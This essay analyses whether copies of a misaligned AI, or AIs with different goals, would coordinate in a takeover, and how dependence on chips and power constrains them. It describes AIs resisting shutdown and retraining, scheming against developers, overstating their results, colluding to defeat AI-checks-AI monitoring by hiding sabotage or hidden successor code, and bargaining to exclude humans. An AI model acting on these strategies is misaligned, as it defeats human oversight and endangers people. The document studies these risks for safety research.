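# Whether Copies of a Misaligned AI Would Act Together, and How the Need for Hardware Limits AI Takeover

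## What is being asked: copies, misalignment and takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised early forms of this concern in the first decades of computing, and recent advances in AI have revived it. People who describe a takeover often imagine many AI systems, and they tend to assume that these systems would act together against humanity. They also tend to assume that the systems could act on the physical world once they chose to, although AI runs on chips and electricity that people manufacture, supply and maintain.

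The remaining questions are who would side with whom and what physical means they would have. Answering one does not settle the other. AIs in perfect agreement could still lose to people able to cut the power. A divided population of AIs could still push humans aside if it were self-sufficient, meaning it could survive and multiply with every human dead.

### One file, many instances

Current AI systems run on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training,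 for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Training produces a file of weights, which is loaded onto chips to run the model.

Making the file is the expensive part. Anyone who has it can start as many processes from it as their chips allow, and each running process is an instance, or copy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 a company trains the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a human can do from a computer. He estimated that if the company then used its training hardware to run the model, it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate rests on speculative forecasts of training and running costs, so it is reliable to an order of magnitude at best. But it seems right that if training costs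 vastly more than running, the first such model could be run in very large numbers almost at once.

All instances of a model share its weights, and with them its knowledge, skills and trained dispositions, but they differ in their instructions, tasks and memories. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so anything an instance learns stays in its context (the text it is working from, including its own earlier output) or in external memory, such as a file of notes. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two agents with the same persona can build up different memories in this way. An agent can also keep its history when its operator replaces the underlying model, though the new model may use the same notes differently.

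It is unclear what should count as one AI. *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of aspens that is a single organism, contrasts the view that the individual could be one conversation with the view that it could be every conversation running on the same weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* draws finer distinctions, based on whether two actions share the same weights, pre-training run, context, memory or training reward.

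AI instances can share weights without being trained to work together, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a developer has one model play a game as three players, red, blue and green, and rewards each player's moves only by that player's own score. Training gives red's moves no direct incentive to help green, even though both run on the same weights. Or suppose a developer has two unrelated models take turns and rewards them as a single player. Training then favours joint strategies, even though the models share no weights. Sharing weights probably makes cooperation easier, since the instances represent the world in similar ways, but it does not by itself give them a common goal.

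Further training turns a model into a new version with different weights, and a later version that replaces an earlier one is called its successor. Versions that come from the same pre-training run still have much in common. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* suggests that problems such as scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, are more correlated across models with a shared training history. It also suggests that such models might have similar enough goals to be inclined to coordinate.

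### Misalignment

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A stolen model could therefore, in principle, be aligned to the thief but misaligned with its developer.

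Misalignment can arise because the goal used in training was a poor proxy for the intended one, or because the model learned the wrong lesson from its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also stresses that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea is misaligned, but this is no cause for worry. Arguments for the risk of AI takeover require much more severe misalignment, such as an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity.

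Whether copies of a misaligned AI would act together depends partly on where the bad goal comes from. If training has left it in the weights, every instance has it. If it comes from a strange instruction or a corrupted memory, one instance may go wrong while thousands of others behave normally and might report the faulty one.

In Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes, the danger comes from the number of AIs with roughly human abilities. He explicitly assumes that these AIs coordinate, and leaves discussion of that assumption for later. Many other takeover stories add superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

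### Three outcomes that people run together

AIs could escape human control, they could rule while humans live on, or humanity could die out. Writers often switch between these outcomes without distinguishing them. On the blog Cold Takes, for example, "defeat" covers people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on this distinction, since plans to contain the AI and recover only help if control can be regained, and otherwise prevention is the only option. Even a loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse can fall well short of takeover. For example, a rogue deployment, in which a few instances run on hardware without its owner's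 permission, might do serious damage before engineers find it and shut it down.

Loss of control can also happen without an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humans can lose control of their own institutions without any AI gaining it. That may well be a serious danger, but it differs from takeover, in which AIs end up holding power.

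In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes takeover from extinction. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding power they acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals. He estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction if a takeover happens. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected death toll from a takeover is roughly half of everyone alive.

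Most of the extinction risk in this estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from AIs expanding their industry until the planet no longer supports people. The rest comes from the seizure of power and from the chance that AIs specifically want humans dead. The main reason Greenblatt's estimate is not higher is that he thinks sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. One reader replied that they could give no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance to AIs caring even that much. Greenblatt takes takeover seriously and still expects humanity to survive it, though he describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

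### Why AIs with different goals might seek the same things

Both questions start from an argument in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI might care only about calculating digits of pi. He also argued that some intermediate aims would help with nearly all final goals, a pattern he named instrumental convergence. An agent has reason to avoid shutdown so that it can keep working towards its goal, and to resist retraining so that its goal stays the same. More computers, energy and raw materials would also let it calculate more digits of pi, or achieve more of almost any other goal. Humans can switch an AI off, retrain it, and use resources that it could use, so an AI with no ill will towards people could still have reason to disempower them.

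Retellings of Bostrom's argument often drop two qualifications that matter a great deal here. Software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so such an agent may care much less about the survival of any one copy than about the survival of its goal. He also conceded that other powerful agents complicate the whole argument, in ways he thought nobody yet fully understood. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses this second point. It argues that a superintelligence would want to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none.

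The main objection is that AIs might not pursue power even if it would be useful to them. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe has to establish that power would help AIs, that they would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds the usual defences of the last claim inadequate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, AIs' motive to seek power depends partly on their opportunity to gain it, and AIs that could act together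 and had the physical means to win would be closest to the case where the argument is strongest.

Experiments have not resolved this. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviours relevant to loss of control and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the strongest models.

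### The prisoner's dilemma

Agents may fail to work together even when they would all gain from it. In the standard example, two suspects are held separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or testify against the other (defect). In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is suspect A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
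| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

The suspects could also be two misaligned instances, each able to hide the other's misconduct or report it to human supervisors for a reward. In this case, the humans hope the instances defect. Cooperation here means only that the players help each other, which can be very bad for everyone else.

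The result also assumes that the players meet once, cannot make binding promises, and choose independently. These assumptions may not hold for AIs, and independence looks doubtful for two instances with the same weights facing the same decision. The payoffs also have to capture everything each player cares about. If two instances both cared only about how many paperclips exist, they would get the same payoff in every outcome, and neither could gain at the other's expense.

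### AI in late 2026 and the four positions

In late 2026, agents do much of the work given to AI. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it make plans, use tools and keep notes. Agents work alone or in large teams. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR.

A few companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI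 used 10 to 15 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used under half. A few companies could therefore switch off most of the chips that AIs run on, if they knew they should and were still able to.

There are four positions in this debate, and a person can hold more than one. Some writers expect AIs to form a unified bloc that acts as one party against humans, either because copies of one model want the same thing or because AIs with different goals would gain by joining forces. Others expect misaligned AIs to be rivals, with as much to fear from one another as from people. A third group pictures many separate AIs that get most of what they want through trade and law, dealing with humans and with each other. A fourth group argues that AIs need chips, electricity and human labour, whatever they want and whoever they side with, so an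 attack on humanity would cut off their own supply.

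## The view that copies of one AI would act as a single party

One of the earliest detailed arguments that copies would act together concerns emulations, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

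### Test one mind, then copy it

In this argument, every copy of an emulation starts from the same saved file, with the motives and loyalties the emulation had when it was saved. Whoever has the file can run some copies just to examine them, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Because all the copies start out alike, the results also apply to untested copies.

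Shulman accepted that copies doing different work could come to value different things. In his proposal, each member of the superorganism consents to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the saved file. This would provide any number of workers with the same stable motives. Shulman concluded that they could solve collective action problems without any law to make them cooperate. In such problems, including the two-person prisoner's dilemma, everyone gains if all contribute, but each does better by leaving the effort to others.

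For example, suppose a group pays for costly experiments that make its members better workers. If the members then copied themselves without limit, they would drive wages down and lose most of the profit. Ordinary individuals would need patents and courts to stop one another from doing this, but members of a superorganism would hold back on their own because each wants the group to profit.

It is less obvious why a mind would consent to deletion. Shulman noted that many people think survival depends on psychological continuity, and on that view losing one day's copy might be no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. He also argued that a selfish mind could have reason to make its copies less selfish. Suppose A cares only about its own future selves and is about to be copied into B and C. Because A cares equally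 about both, it will probably do best if they care equally about each other, so it has a reason to instil that attitude before the copying.

Shulman expected competition to favor superorganisms. A superorganism could save a worker's state when it was most rested and focused, run a copy for a short job, delete that copy, and give the hardware to another fresh one. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. If workers earned barely enough to rent the hardware they ran on, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for it, so they could become most of the population even if most people would refuse to join one.

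A superorganism would also be hard to deter. Shulman imagined a power that could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If the inhabitants were ordinary people, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could restore its losses from the saved file as it built new hardware, so to its members they would be little different from routine deletion. Shulman did not expect the same harmony between separate superorganisms, and thought two of them would need joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty.

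### From emulations to AI models

An AI model's weights are a saved file of this kind, and much of Shulman's procedure is already normal practice. Developers test a model before release, start every instance from the same weights, and end many instances when a task is done. They do this for convenience and don't need any instance's consent.

Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. Patel argued that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting employees to pursue their employer's aims instead of their own. He was only 25 percent sure that his picture was roughly right. He also expected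 the problem to get worse between the AIs running the firm and its human shareholders, who would know far less than the AIs. A takeover by copies would likewise need the copies to be united and the people outside the group to know far less than they do.

Patel mostly assumes that the copies want the firm to succeed, whereas Shulman's superorganism checks this by testing a mind before copying it. AI developers also test models, but they are looking for misalignment, so a misaligned model has to avoid detection, though only once for all its copies.

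### Strength in numbers

How much unity would matter depends on how many copies there are. Karnofsky's 2022 estimate on Cold Takes, several hundred million, comes from one division. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

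That would be 300 million copies running for a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Google and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He also answered the objection that rival companies and governments would each have AIs and so keep one another in check, arguing that this gives no protection if the AIs are willing to coordinate against people.

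Newer figures give a smaller number. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt guessed about the same for Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a piece of a word). It converts tokens into human work in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically used on software tasks that take a person an hour.

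| | Karnofsky's 2022 estimate | 2025–26 figures, by speed of thought | 2025–26 figures, by software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (FLOP) | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Running one copy (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Copies that could run for a year | 300 million | 3 to 19 million | 100,000 to 6 million |

The new results combine the compute used to train one model with the compute needed to run another. They may be too high, because a larger model probably takes more compute to run. They are lower than Karnofsky's mainly because he assumed a training run 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. *Counting AGIs* (2024) put the date at about 2034, using an Epoch AI projection that allows for limits on electricity.

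A takeover would depend more on how many copies could run at once. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers in late 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers match people only on tasks that AI could already do. A different method, which divides the same computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives only about 100,000 workers.

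That estimate assumed OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with roughly half of it running models. Scaling the estimate to that half gives about 13 million workers. Since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, all the world's AI chips together could have run roughly 170 to 250 million, with the same very wide uncertainty.

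Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware benchmark that allows a rough check. It measures how many coding agents a system can serve for each megawatt its chips draw. Forkast reports that Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt, at 20 tokens per second each, and that the older H200 served about a twentieth as many. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which would be enough for about 9 million agents on H200s or 170 million on GB300s. Both numbers are too high, because the benchmark leaves out power for cooling and other equipment. The agents also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, not an OpenAI model.

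All of these figures are upper limits. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects the leading AI company in 2027 to use only 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers, and much more for their experiments and for generating training data. *Counting AGIs* adds that if an AI needed a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the population would be a thousand times smaller. But capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

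A leading company could probably run very many copies of its model, quite possibly millions. But those copies would have only that company's share of the world's chips, unless they took over other chips or other AIs joined them. Neither their number nor their share of chips would give the copies a reason to cooperate.

### Same weights, different interests

Whether copies have the same interests depends on what their goal refers to. Let *o* be an outcome, meaning a full description of how things turn out, and let *uᵢ(o)* be the value that copy *i* places on it. A world-directed goal is about how the world should be, such as "more paperclips exist". In that case

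*uᵢ(o) = W(o)* for every copy *i*,

where *W(o)* is the number of paperclips in the outcome. The right-hand side does not mention *i*, so all copies rank all outcomes in the same way.

A self-regarding goal refers to whoever holds it, such as "I keep running". In that case

*uᵢ(o) = S(o, i)*,

where *S(o, i)* is how long copy *i* runs in that outcome. Training has put the same formula *S* into every copy, but each copy fills in a different individual for *i*. In the same way, two people who both think "I want the last seat" have the same thought and want incompatible things.

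Suppose there are two copies, A and B, and one chip that can run only one of them. Whichever copy runs will make 100 paperclips. If they struggle over the chip, humans may notice and switch it off.

| Outcome | World-directed: value to A, B | Self-regarding: value to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A runs | 100, 100 | 1, 0 |
| B runs | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Neither runs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the world-directed goal, neither copy cares which of them runs, so they could decide by coin toss. But if the goal is self-regarding, each copy wants the chip for itself. The copy about to lose the chip would give up nothing by reporting the other to the humans, so it has reason to do so if that gives it any chance of running.

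Copies can also have mixed goals. Suppose each copy values paperclips but also values its own running as much as *b* paperclips, so each would prefer to be the one that runs. Whichever copy runs will make 100 paperclips, and B insists on running. If A fights, there is a 1 percent chance that humans switch off the chip, and otherwise each copy is equally likely to win. Giving way is worth 100 paperclips to A, while fighting is worth 99 + 0.495*b* on average, so A gives way if *b* is below about 2. If the chance of a shutdown were 50 percent, A would give way for any *b* below 200. A little selfishness therefore need not make the copies fight, and a watchful human opponent could even make them more willing to yield to each other, as long as the humans do not reward informers.

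Nobody knows which kind of goal a misaligned model would have. Training often scores one attempt at a task at a time, which might favour a self-regarding goal such as "my task is marked as passed". In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt reported that the models of April 2026 tended to overstate their results and play down their errors, which fits that kind of goal better than a plan for the world. But he also thought that Anthropic's constitution deliberately gives its models long-run goals that hold across contexts, and that Anthropic does this much more than OpenAI. He thought, though not confidently, that this made serious misalignment more likely. Copies could share long-run goals of this kind.

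Copies with identical world-directed goals could still coordinate badly. The economist Robin Hanson made this point about minds with perfectly matching values in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the example, A and B might each leave the chip for the other to use, so that it sits idle. Copies with different information could also disagree about which plan would make the most paperclips.

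### Drift and differing instructions

Copies that begin with the same goal may not keep it, because the text that each one works from grows and can change how it behaves. The coding sessions in Artificial Analysis's benchmark run for up to 200 turns, with more than 100,000 tokens of text in some of them. Two instances at the end of such sessions have very different histories. (Further training can change values as well, but a conflict there would be between versions.)

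Greenblatt's guesses suggest that this kind of divergence matters, because they make a few instances going wrong far more likely than a whole model plotting. In April 2026 he put the chance that the best AI systems inside the companies were scheming against their developers in a moderately coherent way at perhaps 0.5 percent, though he expected it to be several times higher by the end of the year. He gave about 8 percent to incidents in which some instances of the best models seriously pursue a strongly misaligned goal that nobody gave them. He thought most of that risk came from misalignment that emerges while large groups of agents work together for a long time. If only some copies go wrong, the others might report them. But bad ideas could also spread from one agent to the next, and drift would then lead copies to act together.

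Hanson thought that preventing drift in values would take a lot of resources. He argued that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change separately, and that detecting this could also take a lot of resources. He pointed out that teams and firms share values much more than nations do. He granted that copies of one well-trained worker would find it easier to agree, but he saw no reason this would produce much more coordination on larger scales.

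Instructions can set copies against each other more directly. A company might have one instance write code and another check that code for sabotage, or two companies might use the same model to negotiate against each other. The checker will work against a saboteur if the instances mostly follow their instructions. But if they share a hidden goal that overrides instructions, the checker has a reason to let the sabotage through, and separate roles protect people much less than they seem to.

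### Deleting copies early

Shulman's answer to drift was to keep copies short-lived. This assumes that the work divides into short jobs, or that a copy can pass on what it has learned without passing on its changed values. Hanson doubted this, writing that if copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills, and that a copy chosen for doing well on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Patel expected that the central AI could keep merging its copies' knowledge back into itself. If Hanson is right, copies with a long-term plan would have to choose between forgetting much of what they learned and letting their values diverge. Written notes offer a middle way, but later copies have to trust them, and humans can read or change them.

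Early deletion also does not remove self-regarding goals. A copy that wants to keep running has reason to resist deletion, however recently it started. Shulman dealt with this by selecting minds that would accept deletion and training them further to accept it, so his superorganism has world-directed goals, or something close to them, before the copying starts. AI developers can delete an instance without its consent, which may limit drift but does not make a selfish instance loyal to the next one.

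### Agreeing before anyone knows who is who

Copies with self-regarding goals might still cooperate if they could settle the terms in advance. Suppose A and B, who each want to run, could agree on a rule before learning which of them is which. A coin toss gives each a 50 percent chance of running. A struggle gives each a lower chance, since humans may switch off the chip, so both prefer the coin toss. Shulman's point that A would want B and C to care about each other is similar, except that the original decides for its copies. Hanson also thought that copies could agree to terms before they existed, including that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for their hardware. He took this as a reason to expect cooperation to come mostly from contracts rather than from the shared values that Shulman emphasized.

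Once the coin lands, the loser knows it has lost and gains nothing by keeping its promise. This is a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot make a promise that each will still have reason to keep later. The agreement holds only if someone can enforce it, or if the copies have a lasting disposition to keep such agreements. Copies that are hiding from humans cannot use the courts. A disposition would have to come from training, which developers control, or from changes the AI makes to itself. The copies may also have no chance to meet before they know their roles, because an instance often learns its role from the first lines of its instructions. It could still ask which rule it would have agreed to and follow that, but only if it is already disposed to keep promises it never made.

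### Facing an exact twin

The remaining reply applies even if copies don't care about each other and make no promises. Suppose two instances with the same weights play the prisoner's dilemma, receive exactly the same input, and choose without randomness. They must make the same choice, so neither can exploit the other. With the payoffs given earlier, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so each should cooperate for its own sake.

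Philosophers disagree about this argument. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, and each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, so even exact copies that follow this theory would both defect. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option that would be the best news. Cooperating would be good news because it means that the twin is cooperating too. The argument therefore depends on the copies reasoning in the evidential way or in some other way that takes account of the link between their choices.

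The link between the copies' choices must also be strong. Let *q* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. An evidential reasoner expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, or when *q* is above 5/7 (about 71 percent). For exact twins, *q* is 100 percent. It would be lower for real instances, because they usually differ in their instructions and histories, and models' outputs are often partly random. How much lower is hard to say, and probably depends on how much those differences affect the decision.

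Being identical can even make it harder for copies to coordinate. In the one-chip example, two perfect twins would both claim the chip or both stand aside, but they need one to claim it and the other to stand aside. They could use a random number or a serial number to decide, but then one of them learns it has lost, and the commitment problem returns. The twin argument works best where both copies gain by doing the same thing, such as hiding each other's misconduct. It gives a selfish copy much less reason to sacrifice itself the way members of Shulman's superorganism would.

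The link between copies' choices can also help people. An instance that cannot tell a test from a real chance to rebel would expect that, if it chose to rebel, its copies would probably do the same in tests, where developers could catch one and shut down the rest.

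## The view that AIs with different goals would unite against humans

AIs with different weights and different goals might also join forces. One company's AI might want paperclips and another's staples, but both could get more of what they want in a world that people no longer control. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and thought they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

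Thane Ruthenis defended this view in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). The essay answers a proposal for controlling AIs whose goals nobody has managed to check. The reasoning behind the proposal is that AIs misaligned with people are probably misaligned with each other too, so people could make them supervise one another and reward any that report a plot. People would also move first, since they choose where each AI runs and under what conditions.

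### Why different goals leave room for an alliance

Suppose AI P wants paperclips and AI S wants staples. Each values controlling all the world's resources at 1 and controlling none at 0. While humans are in charge, each gets 0.01. If P and S push humans aside and then toss a coin for all the resources, each has an expected value of 0.5, so both gain by joining forces even though one will end up with nothing.

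An alliance between AIs would not work if their goals were exact opposites, such as making paperclips and destroying them. Whatever one AI gained the other would lose, so no deal could leave both better off than under human rule. Developers could try to train AIs with opposite goals, but they would need much finer control over an AI's goals than they have now.

P could gain as much by allying with the humans. If they defeated S together and then tossed a coin, P would again expect 0.5. So the gains from an alliance do not explain why humans would be left out. Ruthenis offers three explanations, and in each, AIs can make deals with one another that people cannot join.

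### Predicting one another without talking

One explanation draws on logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and asks what would happen if every agent running that procedure made the same choice. This reasoning is easiest to accept for exact copies, but Ruthenis extends it to AIs that started out very different. For any situation and goal there is a best action, and deciding well means predicting it. Poor reasoners make different mistakes, but superintelligences would reason well about the same facts, so their methods should converge. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. It would see that if it chose to conspire and share the gains honestly, the others would too, so they could form a conspiracy without exchanging messages that supervisors might intercept.

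People could not take part because they cannot reproduce an AI's reasoning. Ruthenis compares them to one of three suspects who are questioned separately. The other two know each other well enough to invent the same alibi, so the third suspect's different story looks like a lie, although the other two never meant any harm.

An AI might also plan to look cooperative and then cheat. Ruthenis replies that if this worked better, every superintelligence would discover it and expect it from the others, and they would all lose the alliance. Good reasoners would therefore reject it.

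However, similar reasoning need not lead to the same choice. Two chess players can understand the game equally well and still make moves that hurt each other. P and S may use the same methods, but they apply them to different goals. As with exact twins, being predictable is not enough for cooperation unless the AIs also treat their choices as linked. It is unclear whether every very capable AI would do so. The link would also have to be strong. That may be realistic for instances of one model, but it is much harder to defend for AIs that different companies built in different ways.

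AIs that cannot talk would also have to choose the same way to "share the gains honestly". If one AI brings more chips and the other brings a better plan, there are several reasonable ways to divide the world.

People also may not be shut out as completely as the third suspect. A superintelligence should find humans easier to predict than other superintelligences, but humans could not predict the AI, so they could not make their cooperation depend on what it would do. Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky was far too confident that AI minds would be alien. He argued that AIs may learn much of how to think by predicting humans. If so, people might understand the first dangerous AIs better than Ruthenis expects.

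A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected, more practically, that much software handles a short request and then loses all memory of it. An AI used this way might assess a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building. It would not know who sent either request or whether anyone was watching, and a version slimmed down for speed would have little time to think about other AIs. These limits are a good reason to build systems this way. But many agents now carry out long tasks and keep notes, so the objection applies to less of what AI does than it did in 2023.

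### Merging into a joint successor

AIs might also unite by building a new AI that serves all of them. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but find it harder to make managers and staff serve the owners. Two AIs could instead create a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which score how good each outcome is, and give it everything they own. Each would only need to check the new AI while it was being built. Dai thought this was much easier than proving what an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

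Ruthenis expects superintelligences to find a way to specify their own goals exactly, even if they start out as unreadable arrays of numbers. They could not build a joint successor while humans were still in the way. But if each AI expected them to build one once the humans were gone, it would have less reason to fear that its allies would then take everything.

For example, suppose P and S are competing for 100 factory sites. Each of the first 50 can make 3 tonnes of paperclips or 1 tonne of staples, and each of the other 50 can make 1 tonne of paperclips or 3 tonnes of staples. Whoever won all the sites would make 200 tonnes of its own product. A joint successor would maximise

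*V = w × (tonnes of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (tonnes of staples)*,

where *w* is the weight that the two AIs agree to give P's goal. If *w* is ½, the successor uses every site for the product it is better at.

| Arrangement | Paperclips P expects (tonnes) | Staples S expects (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| War with even odds that ruins a fifth of each kind of site | 80 | 80 |
| Coin toss for all the sites | 100 | 100 |
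| Each takes half of each kind of site | 100 | 100 |
| Joint successor | 150 | 150 |

Both AIs do better with the successor than with an even chance of winning everything. They could also get 150 tonnes each by trade, with P taking the sites that suit paperclips and S taking the rest, but then each would have to guard its sites against the other. Scott Alexander gives further reasons to merge in a passage quoted in *Values handshakes*. War could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and a losing superintelligence might destroy what it could not keep. Two superintelligences might also know in advance who would win, which would make fighting pointless.

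Alexander suggests setting the weights by each side's chance of victory, so that an AI with a 60 percent chance gets 60 percent of the mix. A weighted sum may not produce that split. With the sites above, any *w* between ¼ and ¾ gives the same 150 tonnes of each product. If every site were equally good for both products, a *w* of 0.6 would use them all for paperclips, because each tonne of paperclips would score 0.6 and each tonne of staples 0.4. S would get nothing, so it should refuse. The successor could divide such sites 60 to 40 by maximising 0.6 ln(paperclips) + 0.4 ln(staples). So the AIs would have to agree on the formula as well as the weights, and each would have reason to exaggerate its strength.

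They would also need some way to enforce the deal. Suppose P would win a war nine times in ten, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with P winning on nine of the numbers. If P loses the roll, it can start the war anyway. S's overall probability of losing everything is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, so S gains nothing from the agreement unless it can verify that P would accept losing.

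### Checking another AI's goals

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could check whether other AIs would keep a deal. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI. People could not join these deals because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Ruthenis adds that an AI could teach people how to check but would have no reason to, since every extra party to the deal leaves less for the rest.

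*AGI Ruin* applies this view to a pair of AIs that are supposed to check each other. One designs tiny machines for humans and secretly wants staples, while the other checks the designs for sabotage and secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design, provided the checker can verify the commitment. The design could instead contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would see this code, but the humans would miss it.

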